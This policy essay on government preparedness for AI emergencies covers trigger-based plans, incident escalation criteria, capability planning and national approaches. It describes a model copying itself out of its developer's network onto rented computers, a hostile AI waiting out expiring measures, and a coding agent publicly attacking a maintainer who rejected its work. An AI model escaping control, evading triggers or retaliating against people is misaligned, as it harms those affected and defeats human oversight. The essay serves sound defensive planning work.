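An official who first hears of a runaway agent during an emergency has to learn what it is, who may act and what the law allows before responding usefully. Much of this work does not depend on the details of the emergency, so a government can do it beforehand. Once the agents had spread in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the players wished they had done this work earlier.

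The main proposal is a trigger-based plan, in which officials agree in advance which events will count as an emergency, who will take charge, and what that person may do. The plan can include automatic halts, but most of it concerns what people will do.

### How a trigger-based plan works

AI developers already make some of these decisions in a simple form, through if-then commitments. A company names a dangerous capability (the "if") and the safety measures it will take once a model has it (the "then"), so it doesn't have to predict when that will happen. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that states need their own, broader version, which must establish well before an emergency which officials will act and with what authority, resources and expertise.

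A government's plan needs five parts:

1. Detection. Someone watches for a specified event and knows whom to call.
2. Authority. A named official, or a deputy, decides whether the event has occurred and takes charge.
3. Permitted action. This official may take some measures at once but needs higher approval for severe ones.
4. Review. At a fixed time, somebody else examines the evidence and decides whether to continue.
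5. Stand-down. Officials lift the measures once they have verified certain facts, which they agreed on beforehand.

Detection is difficult because, as the online essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out, an AI emergency may at first look like an ordinary outage or security failure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven warning indicators for loss of control, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These could help analysts who follow a system for months, but they would make poor triggers because officials could argue for hours about whether a model was scheming. A better trigger is that a copy of the model is running on a machine nobody approved, since two engineers looking at the same records will usually agree on whether this has happened.

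The second and third parts depend on how severe the measure is. Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could install automatic, easily reset measures now with little political difficulty, because stock exchanges, nuclear plants and power grids already have them. He wants these to fail safe, so that tampering with the mechanism disconnects the AI system. Measures designed for a hostile AI would need authorisation at progressively higher levels, and preparing them is politically difficult.

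### An unreleased model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself out of its developer's network and onto rented cloud computers. Without estimating how likely this is, officials can ask who would detect it if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency would consult, and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down.

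Suppose that on a Saturday night a laboratory's security staff find a copy of such a model on 200 machines that somebody has rented under a false company name. This example shows what a plan would change.

| Part of the plan | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The laboratory investigates until Monday before telling anyone | The laboratory calls a duty officer within an hour, because an unapproved copy is an agreed trigger |
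| Authority | Three agencies each assume that another is in charge | One named official takes charge |
| Permitted action | Lawyers search for a power to make the cloud provider act | The official orders the provider to suspend all 200 machines at once and preserve their contents |
| Review | Nobody has set a time for one | A second official examines the evidence after six hours |
| Stand-down | The provider reconnects the machines when the customer complains | The machines stay off until engineers have examined them and searched for other copies |

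Suspending the machines makes sense whether a thief or the model itself moved the copy, so the official doesn't need to know which. Preserving the machines' contents lets investigators find out later.

The plan works only if the laboratory makes the call and the provider is within the government's jurisdiction. If the machines are abroad, the official can only make a request, unless an agreement between the two governments gives the order more force. A copy running on thousands of hacked home computers would have no single provider to call.

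### Which incidents should other countries hear about?

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An official works through them in order and reaches one of three results: escalate (countries must coordinate), alert (countries should share information or offer support), or discard.

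The first two criteria filter out incidents that AI did not help to cause and those outside the rules' scope. The third sends three kinds of incident straight to "escalate", even if no one has been harmed yet: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights from its developer's systems, and a developer's loss of control. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. The remaining criteria cover small incidents with a common cause, the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, irreversible damage, and near misses.

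The model on rented computers would therefore count as an international matter on Saturday night. Gomez and colleagues read California's SB 53 as making the removal of weights a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. That is a poor trigger, because the laboratory can detect the removal but usually cannot see what happens afterwards on somebody else's machines.

Gomez and colleagues left out intent because officials can rarely establish it early. The health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. In RAND's exercise, a trigger that did not depend on blame would have let the players start protecting networks and warning other countries, though it would not have resolved their dilemma over China.

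The researchers tried the criteria on ten real incidents. They rated five as "escalate", including GTG-1002's espionage campaign, and two as "alert", including one in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. They discarded the other three. Israel's targeting systems were among these because the criteria follow existing regulations in exempting military uses. The criteria therefore offer little help with a military clash.

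The test covered only ten incidents, and the same people wrote the criteria and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. Their most useful finding is about slow harms, which have no single event to report. They suggest raising an alarm when the rate of harm changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. The same method might suit a gradual loss of control if developers counted small failures of control and shared the figures, but there are currently too few records to establish what is normal.

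### What would a government need to be able to do?

A named official also needs the means to act, so Mengesha and colleagues borrow capability-based planning from defence. This method starts from the abilities a government would need across many different emergencies. The usual alternative is to rank emergencies by likelihood and prepare for the top ones. Influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting preparations did not allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms.

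The researchers considered four classes of emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each class they chose three pairs of opposites. In the cyber class, for example, the harm is intended or unintended, access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and a person approves the crucial action or the AI acts alone. The researchers then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. This method keeps planners from filling the list with whatever worries them most. In an earlier American list of capabilities, for example, 12 of the 15 underlying scenarios concerned terrorism.

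In their scheme, a capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. They listed 65. For each capability and scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise the capability in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

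In the 2026 pilot, the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. All but one of these generally required preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can handle more of the response.

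If a response needs all 12 capabilities, having most of them ready is not enough. When each is ready with a probability of 0.9 and failures are independent, the probability that all 12 are ready is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each would have to be ready with a probability of about 0.99.

But Mengesha and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and say they do not hold the results strongly. The ratings are their own judgements about things no government has ever done, and they say a different team would have drawn up different scenarios. A response that lacks one "indispensable" capability might still save many lives. Rating every capability for every scenario would also be a large job, since 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios make 1,820 pairs, each needing up to five ratings.

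The pilot is more persuasive about where to begin. The researchers compared several rules a government might use to set priorities, such as avoiding harmful side effects or insuring against the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost all of them. The strictest rule counted only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed systems qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability. Coordination is therefore a cheap and sensible first investment, but officials who can only coordinate may be unable to stop a crisis.

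The method doesn't cover when to act, so it complements trigger-based plans but doesn't replace them. Somani and colleagues at RAND have worked on this gap for loss of control. They recommend agreed criteria for detection, escalation protocols that developers rehearse regularly, and protected channels for employees who report danger. According to Gruetzemacher, a later RAND outline by Boudreaux and colleagues, from October 2025, concentrates on the institutions and governance that a response plan would need.

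### Did governments prepare for earlier crises?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) examines the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. Mengesha and colleagues take from it that governments built their response networks during these crises rather than beforehand. They conclude that governments should name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis now, and check which contacts they already have with laboratories, cloud providers and allies.

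The cases support that advice, but the history is more mixed. In 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had powers, experts and a shared understanding of how banks fail, and they used them quickly. Governments also added to these arrangements during the crisis by making the G20 the main forum for economic cooperation. Chatham House concludes that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones from scratch.

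WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain's recently created National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response with private companies, largely through informal contacts, but some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name. A plan could have got advice to the hospitals sooner, though it could not have included the domain purchase.

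COVID-19 is the worst of the three cases. The World Health Organization could declare an emergency but not enforce a common response, and governments fought over the origin of the disease and the supply of vaccines. The organization had procedures, so a lack of planning does not fully explain the failure. Prior agreement among experts helps less if political leaders do not accept those experts' authority, which could easily happen in a dispute over whose AI caused a disaster.

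Chatham House recommends drafting agreements now so that they are ready when needed. American officials had drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, years before governments were willing to adopt it in 2016. Chatham House also wants governments to have emergency powers, which could include demanding data from a company or temporarily restricting a system. These powers would take effect automatically when specified triggers were met, with limits set by courts and public scrutiny.

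### China, Britain and the United States

China has gone furthest in including AI in its official emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need broad monitoring and prevention. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* how this fits an older system with four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance that applies these phases to generative AI services and defines ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

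Being on the list does not mean that China is ready for a runaway model. The committee's guidance is for companies that provide AI services, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped, and want regulators to require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and set thresholds for action.

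Britain has good general systems for managing emergencies but has not clearly assigned responsibility for AI. Mengesha and colleagues report that the official risk register treats AI as a chronic problem, not as a possible sudden emergency. The risk assessment behind it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. In 2026 the government reviewed all 23 of its national response capabilities, and the researchers consider this review the only current way to prepare for an acute AI emergency. But no body is responsible for working out which capabilities such an emergency would require.

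Political attention has since increased. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027, based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, which the Prime Minister's Office sets out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Such a principle can unite governments, but it doesn't specify whom a duty officer should call.

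The US federal government has relied heavily on private arrangements. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that officials were working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised the strategy as "ad-hoc". Such measures may work well, but hospitals and state governments cannot rehearse them while they remain secret.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes proposals from November 2026 for new emergency powers, none of which was law at publication. California's governor recommended a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger". As Bureau of AI describes them, neither proposal specifies what evidence would be enough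 to justify using these powers. Officials would have to decide that during the emergency, probably while the company's lawyers argued against intervention.

Similar gaps exist elsewhere. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven (fewer than 30 per cent) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear weaknesses in emergency response and cross-border exercises. The assessment excluded military AI and could not count secret preparations, so it may understate what some governments can do.

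### When a plan decides too much

George would have had reservations about this, since he wanted presidents to be able to change a plan as they went along. Kennedy did so repeatedly in the missile crisis. For instance, after a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, he refused to carry out the contingency plan to bomb an anti-aircraft site. If that plan had been automatic, a few exhausted Soviet officers could have triggered an American attack on Soviet troops.

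Germany's war plan in 1914 was a more extreme case. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II, hoping that Britain and France would stay out of the war, asked to send the whole German army against Russia. The plan required an attack in the west, and his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Historians disagree about how far such plans caused the war, but this one limited the Kaiser's choices.

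A false alarm can also trigger a plan. Suppose a model escapes once in ten years, and the alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sounding by mistake each day. Over those 3,650 days there would be between three and four false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be real. Shutting down a national network each time would do far more harm than good.

An opponent who knows the trigger can also stay just below it. A thief who knows that 100 unapproved copies will bring a response may stop at 99. Keeping triggers secret makes this harder, but it prevents a government from telling a rival beforehand what its emergency measures will look like.

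Defenders of planning can answer much of this by making the first steps cheap and reversible. A measure is worth taking if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds its cost. If suspending the 200 rented machines costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, it is worth doing when the alarm has more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. For a network shutdown that costs $5 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm, the chance must be more than 50 per cent. If one alarm in five is real, an official should suspend the machines and leave the network running while investigators look for more evidence.

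Gruetzemacher similarly considers automatic measures generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would be so damaging, but he allows for exceptions if people might lose the ability to act at all. He also recommends reserves of food, medicine and electricity, which would reduce the harm from a shutdown and so make leaders more willing to order one when necessary.

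Expiry dates are another safeguard. MacArthur's orders on what to do if he met Chinese troops in Korea were a kind of trigger-based plan. If they had lapsed every two weeks, Truman's advisers could not have kept them in force without raising the matter with him.

Expiry dates work less well for the measures themselves, because a hostile AI could wait for them to end. A government could instead set an expiry date for the official's authority. When that authority expires, the restrictions would stay in place for a short, fixed period, during which a more senior person must either renew them or order that they be lifted safely. AI systems could then return in a restricted "safe mode", as Gruetzemacher suggests, while engineers check them.

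Regular exercises show whether people can actually carry out a plan. Much of the experience with such exercises comes from cybersecurity. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) advises planners to test and train with an approved plan, record the lessons and update it. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) adds that governments and companies need an agreed way to decide whether an incident is serious enough to activate a joint plan. For the model on rented computers, an exercise could be as simple as calling the cloud provider on a Saturday night and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can suspend a customer's machines.

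Exercises can also preserve officials' ability to improvise, provided that following the plan is sometimes the wrong response. Some exercises should contain a false alarm, and others an emergency that the plan does not fit, such as a runaway model that helps run a hospital. Officials who have practised only the expected case may follow the plan and suspend machines the hospital depends on.
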